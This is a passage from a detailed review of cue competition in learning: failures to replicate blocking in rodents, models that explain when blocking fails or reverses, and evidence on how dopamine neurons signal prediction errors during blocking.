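Other results from the same laboratory fit the inference account less well. Showing rats that two cues together led to a *stronger* shock did not reliably increase blocking. Beckers and colleagues suggest that rats may assume additivity by default, in which case this training could add little. Pilot work had also found almost no blocking after four pairings of A with shock, weak blocking after eight and strong blocking after 12. A slowly growing association would explain this gradual change, but it is not obvious why an inference would produce it.

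In several earlier studies with people, blocking was strong when participants had learned that two harmful foods together caused a worse reaction than either alone, and small or absent when they had learned that the reaction was the same. Teaching participants either rule after the blocking trials had a similar effect. They must therefore have kept enough information about the blocked food to judge it differently later, which is hard to explain as a simple failure to learn.

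But blocking does not always depend on additivity. In *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023) compared two versions of the allergy task in three experiments with 600 people. In the additive version, participants first learned that two foods could combine to cause a stronger allergy. In the non-additive version, the only outcomes were an allergy or no allergy.

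In the first experiment, only the additive version produced reliable blocking, and the effect was small (0.22 standard deviations). In each of the other two, 200 people did both versions, and blocking was strong in the additive version (0.77 and 0.78 standard deviations) and the non-additive one (0.76 and 0.90). These people did not need an additivity rule to discount the redundant food. Weaker non-additive blocking correlated with a greater tendency to see purpose in random events, while weaker additive blocking correlated with all-or-nothing thinking. This suggests that the two versions draw on partly different processes, although the correlations do not establish what those processes are.

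Distraction and time pressure should help separate reasoning from automatic association, but the results are mixed. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments in which a demanding second task reduced blocking, as expected if blocking takes effort. Vogel and colleagues found no such reduction with their memory task. In a study by Vadillo and Matute, participants under time pressure rated the target cue *higher* than control cues. *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition* calls this result hard to explain by either reasoning or association.

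Reasoning and association could also work together. Thorwart and Livesey (2016), in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, suggest that both may contribute to a single expectation of the outcome. The prediction error would then depend on reasoning as well as associations, so a belief about additivity could change how much a person learned about a blocked cue. A belief acquired after training could not change that learning, but it could still affect how the person turned associations into judgements, another route that Thorwart and Livesey propose.

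## When does cue competition fail or reverse?

Beckers and colleagues abolished blocking in rats by changing the animals' earlier experience, as if the rats were reasoning about causes. Around the same time, Beckers began looking for a standard procedure that would reliably produce blocking, to use in studying the brain, but the search failed. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments with 87 mice and 212 rats, and none of them showed a statistically reliable blocking effect.

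### Fifteen failures

These were all the animal blocking experiments Beckers had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early studies that had also failed but whose records were missing. Every experiment used the different-cue control, in which the comparison animals first learn about a third cue, B.

| Experiments | Animals | Outcome | Behaviour measured | Cue A | Added cue X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
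| 1–4 | 87 mice | Shock | Nose-poking for food | Light or sound | Sound or light |
| 5–6 | 48 rats | Shock | Lever-pressing for sugar solution | Sound | Another sound |
| 7–10 | 32 rats | Shock | Lever-pressing for water | Sound | Another sound |
| 11–14 | 72 rats | Food | Checking the food tray | Sound | Another sound |
| 15 | 60 rats | Food | Checking the food tray | Sound | Light |

In eight of the 15 experiments, the groups differed in the direction of blocking, about as many as expected by chance. Experiments 5 and 8 came close to statistical significance, but very similar follow-up experiments found nothing. Taken together, the results were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. This ratio fell to five when the researchers excluded experiments in which animals responded so little or so much that a difference might not have shown.

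The last experiment copied a successful one by Taylor and colleagues (2008) as exactly as possible. A journal editor approved the plan in advance, and with 30 rats per group, the experiment had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The rats had 150 pairings of a sound with food, then 50 pairings of the sound and a light with food. When the light later came on alone, neither group checked the tray more than usual. The rats could learn about the light, because they checked a little more often after ten pairings of the light alone with food. The sound had apparently overshadowed the light so strongly in both groups that blocking could not reduce their response to it any further. The experiment therefore failed to reproduce the original result but provided little evidence about blocking itself.

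Experiments 7 to 10 had only four rats per group. Maes and colleagues estimated that even these had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, based on the very large effects found in similar published experiments. But if researchers tend not to publish failures, as Maes and colleagues suspect, published effects will be too large on average, and so will these estimates. If the true blocking effect in the ten experiments with two sounds was 0.8 standard deviations, about what Taylor and colleagues found, the chance that all ten would miss it with groups of these sizes is about 0.3%. If the true effect was 0.4 standard deviations, the chance is about 13%. The failures are therefore good evidence against a large effect in these procedures but weak evidence against a small one.

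Maes and colleagues accepted that blocking exists but thought that loose control groups had made it look more common than it is. In many published experiments, for example, the control animals learn in the first stage that A is *not* followed by the outcome. If they later respond more to X than the blocking group does, the difference may come partly from the controls, because A overshadows X less than usual after this training.

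### Are similar cues harder to block?

In a reply, *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto (2018) argued that the failures were predictable. In experiments 5 to 14, A and X were both sounds, and several models predict little blocking between similar cues.

These models build on an idea that John Pearce published in 1987. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, an animal's prediction from a compound is the sum of its predictions from the separate cues. Pearce proposed that the animal instead learns about the whole compound as one pattern, or *configuration*. The more similar two patterns are, the more of what the animal knows about one carries over to the other. By Pearce's rule, a compound of two equally noticeable cues has a similarity of 0.5 to either cue alone.

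Suppose A has reached a strength of 1 in a blocking experiment. In Pearce's model, half of this strength carries over when A and X first appear together, so the animal predicts 0.5 and the prediction error is 0.5. The pattern AX therefore gains a strength of 0.5 of its own, and half of that carries over when X appears alone, giving a prediction of 0.25. In a control animal that learned about B instead of A, nothing carries over to AX, so AX rises to 1 and X alone produces a prediction of 0.5. The Rescorla–Wagner model also predicts 0.5 for the control animal but 0 for the blocked one, so the blocking effect is half as large in Pearce's model.

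Newer versions let the amount of carry-over vary. If a fraction g carries over each time, the blocked animal ends with g(1 − g) and the control with g, a difference of g². When g is 0.2, the predictions for X are 0.16 and 0.20, and an experiment of ordinary size would almost certainly fail to tell them apart. Soto argued that animals are more likely to learn a compound as a whole when its cues come from the same sense. Kehoe and colleagues trained rabbits on two cues separately and then presented the cues together. The rabbits responded more to the pair than to either cue alone if the cues came from different senses, but not if they came from the same one.

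Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018), in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, replied that this does not match what their animals did. If little carries over, both groups should respond weakly to X, but in the experiments with two sounds both groups responded strongly. Soto's own model does predict strong responding, because in it an animal can treat very similar cues as signs of a single hidden cause and apply whatever it learns about one fully to the others. But two sounds that a rat treated this way should not overshadow each other, and other experimenters have found that sounds do. They have also found blocking between sounds, including in studies whose procedures Maes and colleagues had followed closely. The models can fit both blocking and its absence, since none of them specifies beforehand how similar two cues must be for blocking to disappear.

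Whether two cues belong to the same sense may not be a good guide to how they interact. Aydin and Pearce found that pigeons combined their predictions from two visual cues when the cues lasted 30 seconds but not when they lasted 10. In honeybees, similarity between cues seems to make little difference to blocking. At the time of this exchange, both sides acknowledged that nobody had directly tested whether using the same sense for both cues weakens blocking in rodents. Soto's explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the failures and still needs that test.

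Five experiments used a light and a sound, and in three the control animals responded too little to X for blocking to show. In the other two, both with mice, a light should have blocked a sound. Soto suggested that the sounds were much more noticeable to the mice than the lights. The mice may also have had too little training. Sanderson and colleagues later found that a light blocked a noise in mice only when training with the light continued long after behaviour had levelled off.

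In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) accused Maes and colleagues of testing a distorted version of blocking. Kamin had chosen a noise and a light that rats learned about equally fast, whereas some of the later experiments used badly matched cues. In the first mouse experiment, for example, both groups almost completely stopped nose-poking during the added cue. Kamin had also reported only the first test of the added cue, whereas Maes and colleagues averaged over several tests without the outcome. Responding fades in both groups over such tests, which probably shrinks any difference between them. Seraganian also objected that every experiment used the same kind of control group.

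The complaint about averaging is reasonable and was easy to check, because Maes and colleagues had put their data online, but Seraganian did not report a reanalysis. The complaint about controls is weaker. Kamin's main control rats had fewer shocks than his blocked rats, and the different-cue control corrects this. It is also unclear whether the later experiments distorted anything, since their procedures came from published experiments that had found blocking. If blocking disappears whenever experimenters depart from Kamin's choices in these ways, it is less general than textbooks suggest, as Maes and colleagues had argued.

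### Timing, and who starts the trial

Experiments that vary one condition at a time are more helpful than a string of failures to find cue competition, which cannot show which condition was responsible. Most of these experiments concern overshadowing. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list four changes that reduce overshadowing in rats: more training, longer cues, shorter gaps between trials, and a weaker relationship between cue and outcome.

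*Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues* (Kang, Reverte and colleagues, 2021) reports a way to restore competition when trials come close together. The cues lasted ten seconds and the gap between trials averaged ten seconds, whereas experiments of this kind usually leave minutes between trials. Eight rats could start each trial by poking their noses into a lit hole. Each had a partner that received the same cues and sugar at the same moments but had no control over them.

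All the rats first learned that visual cue A signalled sugar and visual cue B did not. The experimenters then added sound X to A and sound Y to B, and sugar followed both compounds. By the end of training, the rats that started their own trials responded less to X than to Y, as they should if A had blocked X. Their partners responded equally to both sounds, although they had learned the difference between A and B at least as well. B had previously signalled no sugar, so it may have been a weak competitor, and the difference between X and Y may not be pure blocking. But B's weakness can't explain why only one group showed the difference.

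Another experiment tested whether rats learn how often sugar follows a sound or how much the sound changes the chance of sugar. Sugar followed A and X together on 75% of trials, and B and Y together on 25%. A alone always led to sugar, and B alone never did. A rat that learned only how often sugar followed each sound would respond more to X than to Y. But adding X to A lowers the chance of sugar by 25 percentage points, and adding Y to B raises it by 25, so the Rescorla–Wagner model settles on values of −0.25 for X and 0.25 for Y. Across their experiments, Kang and colleagues found competition only in the rats that started their own trials.

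It isn't clear why starting a trial should matter. The partners were not generally worse at learning, which counts against the idea that rats process the cues better when they can wait until they are ready. The partners responded more to the cues overall and easily told the rewarded compound from the less rewarded one. They seem to have learned that the cues predicted sugar without dividing the credit between them. The result needs repeating because each group had only eight rats. If it holds up, standard Pavlovian procedures may underestimate competition in animals that choose when to act.

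Competition can also weaken when a gap separates the cues from the outcome. Alcalá, Ogallar and colleagues (2023), in *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity*, taught people to avoid an unpleasant outcome signalled by sounds. One sound overshadowed another when the outcome began as the sounds ended, but a five-second gap greatly reduced the effect. *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events* reports the same pattern with a nine-second gap. But in a faster task, *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure* found only a weak tendency for a gap to reduce overshadowing, so the effect of a gap may depend on the task.

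### Two handicaps that cancel out

Miller's laboratory combined treatments that each reduce an animal's response to a cue. Rats given two such treatments often responded more than rats given either one alone. In *Overshadowing and latent inhibition counteract each other*, rats first received a cue many times without any outcome (latent inhibition), then received it together with a competing cue and shock (overshadowing). The two effects partly cancelled.

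*Counteraction between overshadowing and degraded contingency treatments* (2006) reports a similar result when the second treatment was extra shocks without the cue, X. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, these shocks reduce fear of X because the chamber becomes associated with shock and competes with X. Presenting a more noticeable cue, A, together with X should therefore reduce that fear further. In the rats, adding A instead lessened the effect of the extra shocks.

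The extended comparator hypothesis predicted this. It holds that the chamber and A each suppress responding to X, but also suppress each other's effects. When the researchers later extinguished A, fear of X returned in rats that had received only the overshadowing treatment. In rats that had received both treatments, extinguishing A brought back the effect of the extra shocks, as expected if A had been suppressing the chamber's effect. Other results conflict with the hypothesis, especially those from laboratories that find no recovery from overshadowing, but standard models with a shared prediction error do not explain this reversal.

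Overshadowing can reverse when cues are long. Miller's group paired a clicking sound with shock eight times, either alone or with a more noticeable tone. When the sounds lasted five seconds, the tone overshadowed the clicks as usual, but when they lasted 25 or 125 seconds, rats feared the clicks more if the tone had accompanied them. Rats normally learn less about a longer cue, so this is another case where two handicaps, here length and competition, cancelled each other out.

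### Finding a place

Animals searching for a hidden goal sometimes use landmarks as separate cues and sometimes seem to fit them into a map. Landmarks are more likely to compete when the animal uses them as separate cues. When an animal with a map notices a new landmark, it can add it to the map even if the old landmarks were enough to find the goal.

*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier finding that people show blocking between landmarks but not between boundaries, such as walls. In the paper's model, the difference arises from two learning systems. One, based on the dorsal striatum, learns which way to go relative to a landmark directly from errors in predicting reward. Once one landmark predicts the goal, little error remains to drive learning about another. The other system, based on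 the hippocampus, uses boundaries to work out where the animal is, and separately learns which places contain rewards. In a simulated pool, removing the original landmark made the model slower to find the platform using the added one, but removing the original boundary caused no such difficulty.

Landmarks do not always compete either. In *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, Deery and Commins (2025) had 60 people search a virtual round pool for a hidden target. One group had eight trials with a bright light on the wall, then eight with the light and a green square. A second group had only the trials with both landmarks, and a third began with a small green triangle instead of the light. Everyone then searched for 60 seconds with only the square to guide them. The first group spent 54% of that time in the correct quarter of the pool, compared with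 59% and 46% for the other two.

Deery and Commins suggest that people form a map when landmarks are equally far from the goal, as they were here, and rely on the nearer landmark when the distances differ. In an earlier experiment, they found that a near landmark overshadowed a far one. Hamilton and Sutherland, who did find blocking in a virtual pool, used four landmarks for 20 trials and then added four more. The number of landmarks or the amount of training could explain the different results. With only 20 people per group, the 2025 experiment could also have missed a modest blocking effect.

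### Taste, smell and sickness

A strong cue can also *improve* learning about a weaker cue presented with it, which is called *potentiation*. *Psychology of Learning* credits its demonstration to Rusiniak, Hankins, Garcia and Brett (1979). Rats learn little about a weak odour that comes before sickness. If they taste something strong along with the odour, they later avoid the odour much more. Alcala, Prados and Urcelay (2023) cite similar effects outside food learning, in fear conditioning and spatial learning.

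The Rescorla–Wagner model cannot produce this result, because it predicts a weaker aversion to the odour when it is conditioned with the taste than when it is conditioned alone. One explanation is that the rat associates the odour with the taste, so the odour reminds it of the taste, which reminds it of being sick. Consistent with this, Durlach and Rescorla (1980) found that extinguishing the taste weakened the rats' aversion to the odour. The comparator hypothesis includes the same indirect route, but subtracts it from the direct association between cue and outcome instead of adding it. Researchers do not understand well what determines whether the indirect route adds or subtracts. The length of the cues may matter, since Westbrook and colleagues (1983) found that tastes overshadowed weak odours when both were brief and potentiated them when they lasted longer.

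Blocking can reverse in the same way. Maes and colleagues cite an experiment by Batson and Batsell (2000) in which rats learned about one flavour and then received it together with a second. The earlier training increased learning about the second flavour, an effect called *augmentation*.

Learning about food and sickness also depends on which cue is paired with which outcome. In *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966), John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. Some rats then became sick from X-rays or a toxin, while others received a shock. The researchers later tested the flavour separately from the light and click. Rats that had been sick drank less of the flavoured water but did not avoid the light and click. Rats that had been shocked avoided the light and click but not the flavour.

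All the rats had received the same compound, so neither cue was simply more noticeable than the other. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each cue would need a different learning rate for each outcome. If taste had a rate of 0.3 for sickness and 0.03 for shock, and the light and click had the reverse, taste would end with 91% of the total strength after sickness and 9% after shock. But the weaker cue might have been ineffective even without a competitor. Garcia and colleagues (1968) checked this by using either the flavour or the size of food pellets as the only cue. Rats still readily associated flavour with sickness and size with shock, but they learned the other combinations poorly. The bias therefore exists without competition, though it can determine which cue gains more strength when cues compete.

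At least part of this bias is probably innate, because experience can hardly explain how early it appears. Adult rats might have learned it, since what they eat often affects their stomachs and what they see and hear often comes before pain. But Gemberling and Domjan (1982) tested one-day-old rats and found that they associated taste with sickness, and the texture of a surface with shock, much more readily than taste with shock or texture with sickness.

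A bias of this kind can protect a cue from blocking. Soto describes work by LoLordo, Jacobs and Foree (1982) in which lights did not readily block tones when the outcome was frightening, and attributes this to the tones being more noticeable. But Foree and LoLordo (1973) had found that pigeons trained with a tone and a light together relied mainly on the tone to avoid shock and mainly on the light to get food. Because the tone's advantage depended on the outcome, loudness alone cannot explain it. Two cues matched for one outcome may also not be matched for another.

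### How dependable is competition?

To see blocking, an experimenter should probably use two brief, dissimilar cues that are equally easy to associate with the outcome. The first cue needs plenty of training before the second is added. The outcome should immediately follow the cues, and the trials should be well spaced. Much of this advice comes from overshadowing experiments or from comparisons between laboratories that differed in many ways, so any single item could be wrong.

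Blocking is real, but a new experiment may well fail to find it, even with a procedure that has worked before. When Maes and colleagues added 11 blocking effects from their own earlier work to the 15 failures, the combined results were more than 100 times as likely if blocking exists as if it does not. However, those 11 effects came from only two papers, and the same researchers could not get the effect again with very similar methods.

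The evidence for cue competition in general is stronger than the evidence for blocking. As Soto points out, the Rescorla–Wagner model and its rivals had to explain overshadowing, unblocking, relative validity and Rescorla's results with shocks outside the cue, as well as blocking. The idea of a shared error also correctly predicted overexpectation before anyone had looked for it. These experiments use different designs and controls, so a flaw in one is unlikely to affect them all. It is much harder to predict how strongly two particular cues will compete, and with long cues or with tastes and odours, one cue may instead increase learning about the other.

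## What does dopamine signal when a cue is blocked?

If cues compete because they share a prediction error, something in the brain should carry that error. The leading candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger that a small group of midbrain neurons release across much of the brain. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that many of these neurons signal an error in predicting reward. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that 55% to 80% of the neurons recorded in monkeys fired more when a reward, or a cue for reward, arrived unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing didn't change when a fully expected reward arrived.

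The Rescorla–Wagner model calculates one error per trial, so it cannot describe neurons that respond first to the cue and then to the reward.

### An error at every moment

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the Rescorla–Wagner rule to events that unfold in time. In their *temporal-difference learning*, every moment has a value, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The error between one moment and the next is

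δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

- r is the reward that arrives between the two moments.
- V(now) and V(next) are the values of the two moments.
- γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. It is unrelated to the γ in the revised Pearce–Hall rule.

The learner then changes V(now) by a fraction of δ. It does not have to wait for the outcome, because it can correct each prediction using the next one.

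Suppose a cue comes on at an unpredictable time, a short delay follows, and then food worth 1 arrives. With a γ of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the errors change as follows:

| Trial | Cue comes on | Delay begins | Food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| After many | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At first only the food is surprising, so only the food produces a prediction error. The error then moves earlier in the trial until only the cue produces one, because nothing predicts when the cue will come on. Dopamine neurons likewise stop responding to a reward and start responding to its cue.

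An error at the start of a cue can also produce learning. If a light comes before a tone that already predicts food, the tone causes a positive error and the light gains value, even if no food follows. This is how the temporal-difference model explains higher-order conditioning, which the Rescorla–Wagner model gets wrong. In one of Kamin's experiments, a feared noise in the last five seconds before a shock slowed learning about a light as much as switching the light off five seconds early. The temporal-difference model may also explain this result. The noise makes the shock unsurprising, but the start of the noise is itself a surprise, and it affects learning about the light much as a shock after a five-second gap does.

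Whether the formula produces cue competition depends on how the learner works out V(now). If V(now) is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, the cues share one error. In a trial with a single moment and nothing after it, that error is r − ΣV, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. A learner could instead store a separate value for every combination of cues. A light that had only ever appeared with a noise would then have no value of its own, whether or not the noise had been trained first, so there would be no blocking to observe.

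### Recording dopamine neurons during blocking

In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) recorded from dopamine neurons in two macaque monkeys during a blocking experiment. The monkeys first learned that fruit juice followed picture A but not picture B. The researchers then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs. On occasional test trials they showed X or Y alone, without juice.

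Monkeys lick at the spout when they expect juice. In the two seconds after a cue appeared, they licked for a median of 323 milliseconds if it was Y and zero if it was X. Their eye movements showed that they had looked at X, so they had not missed it.

The neurons responded much as the monkeys did. Of the 85 tested with both pictures, 39 responded to Y but not to X, 16 responded to both, 30 responded to neither, and none responded only to X. Thirteen of the 16 had also responded to picture B before juice had ever followed it. Waelti and colleagues therefore suspected that these neurons responded to X because it resembled a rewarded picture.

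The responses at the time of the juice bear more directly on the shared error, because that is when an error should cause learning:

| Event | Error expected | Neurons responding |
|---|---|---|
| Juice after A and X, early in compound training | Small | 9 of 38 fired more |
| Juice after B and Y, early in compound training | Large, positive | 19 of 38 fired more |
| No juice after X alone | None | 1 of 85 fired less |
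| No juice after Y alone | Negative | 30 of 85 fired less |
| Juice after X alone | Positive | 3 of 3 fired more |

Fewer neurons responded to the juice on the compound trials because A already predicted it, as expected if the pictures shared one prediction error. If each picture had its own error, X's would have been large on those trials, since X by itself predicted nothing. The neurons responded differently to good and bad surprises, whereas an unsigned error like Pearce and Hall's doesn't distinguish them.

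The comparison between X and Y is harder to interpret, because the monkeys had learned that B meant no juice, a kind of control that Maes and colleagues criticised. Some of the difference between X and Y may therefore not be due to blocking, but that would not change how we interpret the responses to juice. Waelti and colleagues tested only neurons that responded to juice, about 75% to 80% of those they found, so the results do not describe every dopamine neuron.

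### Adding an error where there should be none

Recordings cannot establish that dopamine causes learning. To test this, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during blocking (*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*). A virus had made these neurons sensitive to light, so pulses of blue light through an implanted fibre would make them fire.

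The rats learned to get sugar solution from a port while a sound was on. After 14 or 15 sessions, the researchers added a flashing light to the sound for four days. The sugar stayed the same, so the rats should have learned little about the light. In one group, the researchers used a laser to stimulate the dopamine neurons for one second each time sugar arrived. A second group received the same stimulation between trials. A third received the laser pulses when sugar arrived but lacked the light-sensitive protein needed for the laser to stimulate the neurons.

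When the flashing light later came on alone, the first group spent more time at the port than either control group. Stimulation had prevented blocking, much as a stronger shock did in Kamin's experiments. The effect was clear on the first test trial but fell just short of statistical significance over all three trials (p = 0.055). When the same researchers had demonstrated ordinary blocking with this procedure, they found the opposite pattern, with an effect in the three-trial average but not reliably on the first trial. The evidence from this one test is therefore weaker than its reputation, though later experiments have also produced unblocking by stimulating dopamine neurons.

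Stimulation might have worked by making the sugar more valuable. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by pairing stimulation with one of two flavoured sugar solutions, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. The rats might also have experienced stimulation as a second reward, separate from the sugar, and learned that the light predicted it. Steinberg and colleagues argued that this would require a separate error for each cue, which blocking rules out. But the sound and the light could share one error for sugar and another for stimulation. Only the sugar error would then be zero, so the light could gain credit from the stimulation error without contradicting blocking.

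Their extinction experiments give further evidence for a signed error. Rats normally lost interest in the cue when the sugar was replaced with water or left out. Stimulation when the sugar should have come slowed this loss, and some of the effect lasted into the next day, without further stimulation. A positive signal that partly cancels a negative error would slow the loss in this way. If dopamine only made events more surprising, as in Pearce and Hall's theory, we would expect stimulation to help the rats learn faster that the sugar was gone.

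Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which briefly silencing dopamine neurons mimicked a negative prediction error and could turn a cue into a conditioned inhibitor.

### Blocking in crickets

Researchers can test prediction error in the much smaller brains of insects, but blocking in insects is also disputed. Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, note that early honeybee studies found effects resembling blocking, but later ones concluded that blocking was not robust. Attempts to find it in fruit flies had failed.

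Terao and colleagues found blocking in crickets. Thirsty crickets that had learned to associate a visual pattern with water did not learn about an odour added to the pattern. As in rats, blocking appeared after a single compound trial, which is evidence that loss of attention is not the whole cause. The crickets still waved their mouthparts at the odour, as they do when they smell food, so they had noticed it.

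Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, then tested for what they called *auto-blocking*, in which a cue blocks learning about itself. They gave crickets a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, then paired an odour with unpleasant salt water six times. The next day, with the drug gone, they paired the same odour with salt water twice more. These crickets did not learn to avoid the odour. Crickets that had received the odour and salt water separately under the drug did learn to avoid it from the two later pairings.

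Terao and Mizunami had predicted this from a model of the cricket's brain. In the model, the drug stops dopamine from connecting the odour with avoidance, but the odour still comes to inhibit the dopamine neurons. The next day, the odour cancels those neurons' response to the salt water, so there is no error to learn from. The earlier experiment, which used water as the reward, found auto-blocking with a drug that blocks octopamine, a related messenger, rather than dopamine.

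The researchers concluded that no rival theory could explain auto-blocking, because the others all need two competing cues. The comparator hypothesis does need two, but in Pearce and Hall's theory a cue that predicts an outcome well loses associability even when it is alone. That theory could also explain why the crickets failed to learn, if they formed a hidden prediction under the drug. The one-trial result is better evidence against Pearce and Hall's theory. The experiments also don't establish what the neurons signal, because the researchers blocked the neurons' effects but did not record their activity.

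### Predicting which event comes next

In the standard temporal-difference model, V is a single number that measures how good the future looks and contains no information about what kind of reward is coming. Several experiments suggest that dopamine helps animals learn more than this single value.

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, produced blocking without any reward. Sixteen rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. The researchers then presented A with a new cue, C, on some trials and with another new cue, D, on others, each time followed by X. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about C or D. In half the rats, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons for one second as X began on the trials with C. They paired X with food pellets only after this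 training.

The stimulated rats then checked the food port more during C than during D. They seem to have learned that C led to X, and so later expected food during C. To test whether C had also become valuable in itself, the researchers let the rats press a lever to turn it on. The rats pressed no more for C than for D, although they did press for X. They also pressed a lever to receive the stimulation directly, so the stimulation was working.

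A second experiment, with 28 rats, tested the two explanations against each other. After a moderate number of pairings of two neutral cues, rats respond to the first cue once the second has come to signal food, but after many pairings they respond less. Stimulating dopamine neurons during a moderate number of pairings also reduced responding, as if it had sped up learning about the sequence. If stimulation had added value to the first cue, responding should have increased. In a third experiment, with 12 rats, stimulation helped the animals learn a task in which one cue reversed the meaning of the next. After 280 stimulated trials, they still pressed no more for the first cue than unstimulated rats did.

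These results also weaken the suggestion that stimulation causes unblocking by acting as a separate reward, since rats should then have worked for the cue that preceded it. But the groups were small, so the lack of extra lever-pressing cannot show that dopamine adds no value. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that a cue can become rewarding when researchers pair it many times with dopamine stimulation alone. Monkeys also came to choose a picture that preceded stimulation and juice over one that preceded juice alone, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*.

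Dopamine also contributes to learning about events that follow a reward. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue after the reward instead of before it. Animals normally learned about this cue, but not when the researchers inhibited dopamine neurons during the transition from reward to cue.

Attention may also be involved. Kutlu (2022) found that new cues with no consequences caused dopamine release in mice, and that the response faded as the cues became familiar. Raising or lowering this response changed how well the mice later learned about the cues. A value error should be zero here, because the animal neither expects nor receives a reward.

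### Looking back from the reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a rival theory that does not use reward prediction error. In this theory, animals look back from a reward to work out what caused it, by comparing how often a cue came before the reward with how often it would have done so by chance. Dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, including rewards and cues that the animal has identified as causes of reward.

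The backward association (how often a cue precedes a reward) can differ from the forward association (how often a reward follows the cue). Suppose food always follows a tone and never comes without it. If the experimenter adds an equal number of food deliveries without the tone, food still follows every tone, but a tone precedes only half of the deliveries. If the experimenter instead stops the food but still plays the tone, the tone no longer predicts food, but the backward association stays the same because the animal has no new rewards to look back from.

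Jeong and colleagues ran 11 tests in mice, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for reward prediction errors was strongest. Several results were hard for the standard model to explain:

- Mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, on average every 12 seconds. Their dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience. A prediction error should start high and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place.
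- When a cue stopped leading to sugar, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the cue still caused dopamine release long afterwards.
- Mice learned that one cue led to a second, which led to sugar. Inhibiting dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived should have prevented learning in the standard model, but every mouse learned.
- The dopamine response to a cue grew steadily from the start of training, with no sign of an error moving backwards from the reward, as it does in the table above. Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift earlier that year.

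Blocking does not help to decide between the theories, because the backward-looking theory also reproduced blocking, unblocking and overexpectation in simulations. Extra, uncued rewards reduced the dopamine response to a cue, but this result does not help either. The backward-looking theory predicts it, but so does a shared error if the chamber counts as a cue, as in the Rescorla–Wagner account of contingency. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a temporal-difference model might fit their data if it divided time into moments differently. They regard this flexibility as a fault because it makes the model very hard to refute.

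Qian and colleagues tried to separate the theories by presenting a new cue before some of the extra rewards. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), the extra rewards weakened the original cue more when no cue preceded them. A shared error would produce this result, because animals would attribute the cued rewards partly to the new cue and less to the chamber, which competes with the original cue. A backward-looking theory predicts that both kinds of extra reward should weaken the original cue equally, since it precedes neither. The 2026 paper responds that animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as alike. If so, rewards after the new cue would partly preserve what the animals had learned about the original one, and the result would fit either theory.

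Another 2026 paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, reports that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Ten rewards at ten-minute intervals would therefore teach about as much as 100 at one-minute intervals. This challenges the idea that animals learn a fixed amount from each error. A model with a shared error could include a learning rate that grows with the interval, but the temporal-difference formula doesn't explain why it should.

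### How far is the error shared?

Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a much-improved temporal-difference account or a replacement for it, but they count the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The resemblance is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. Many dopamine neurons elsewhere behave differently.

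The evidence for a shared error in learning about reward is therefore fairly strong. In monkeys, the dopamine response to juice depended on what the other picture predicted, and in rats, adding dopamine restored learning about a redundant cue. The evidence is weaker for learning about danger, although most of Kamin's evidence for blocking came from experiments with shock. Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine neurons in mammals carry prediction errors for unpleasant events.

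It is also unclear whether the brain uses one shared prediction error or several. In some newer models, different dopamine neurons signal errors in different predictions, such as predictions about separate features of a reward. Cues would then compete separately for each feature. Suppose a tone predicted a banana-flavoured drink, and the flavour changed to an equally attractive chocolate when a light was added. There would be an error about flavour but none about value, so the animal could learn that the light meant chocolate without crediting the light for the drink being good. Changing a reward's features without making it better or worse can indeed unblock learning.

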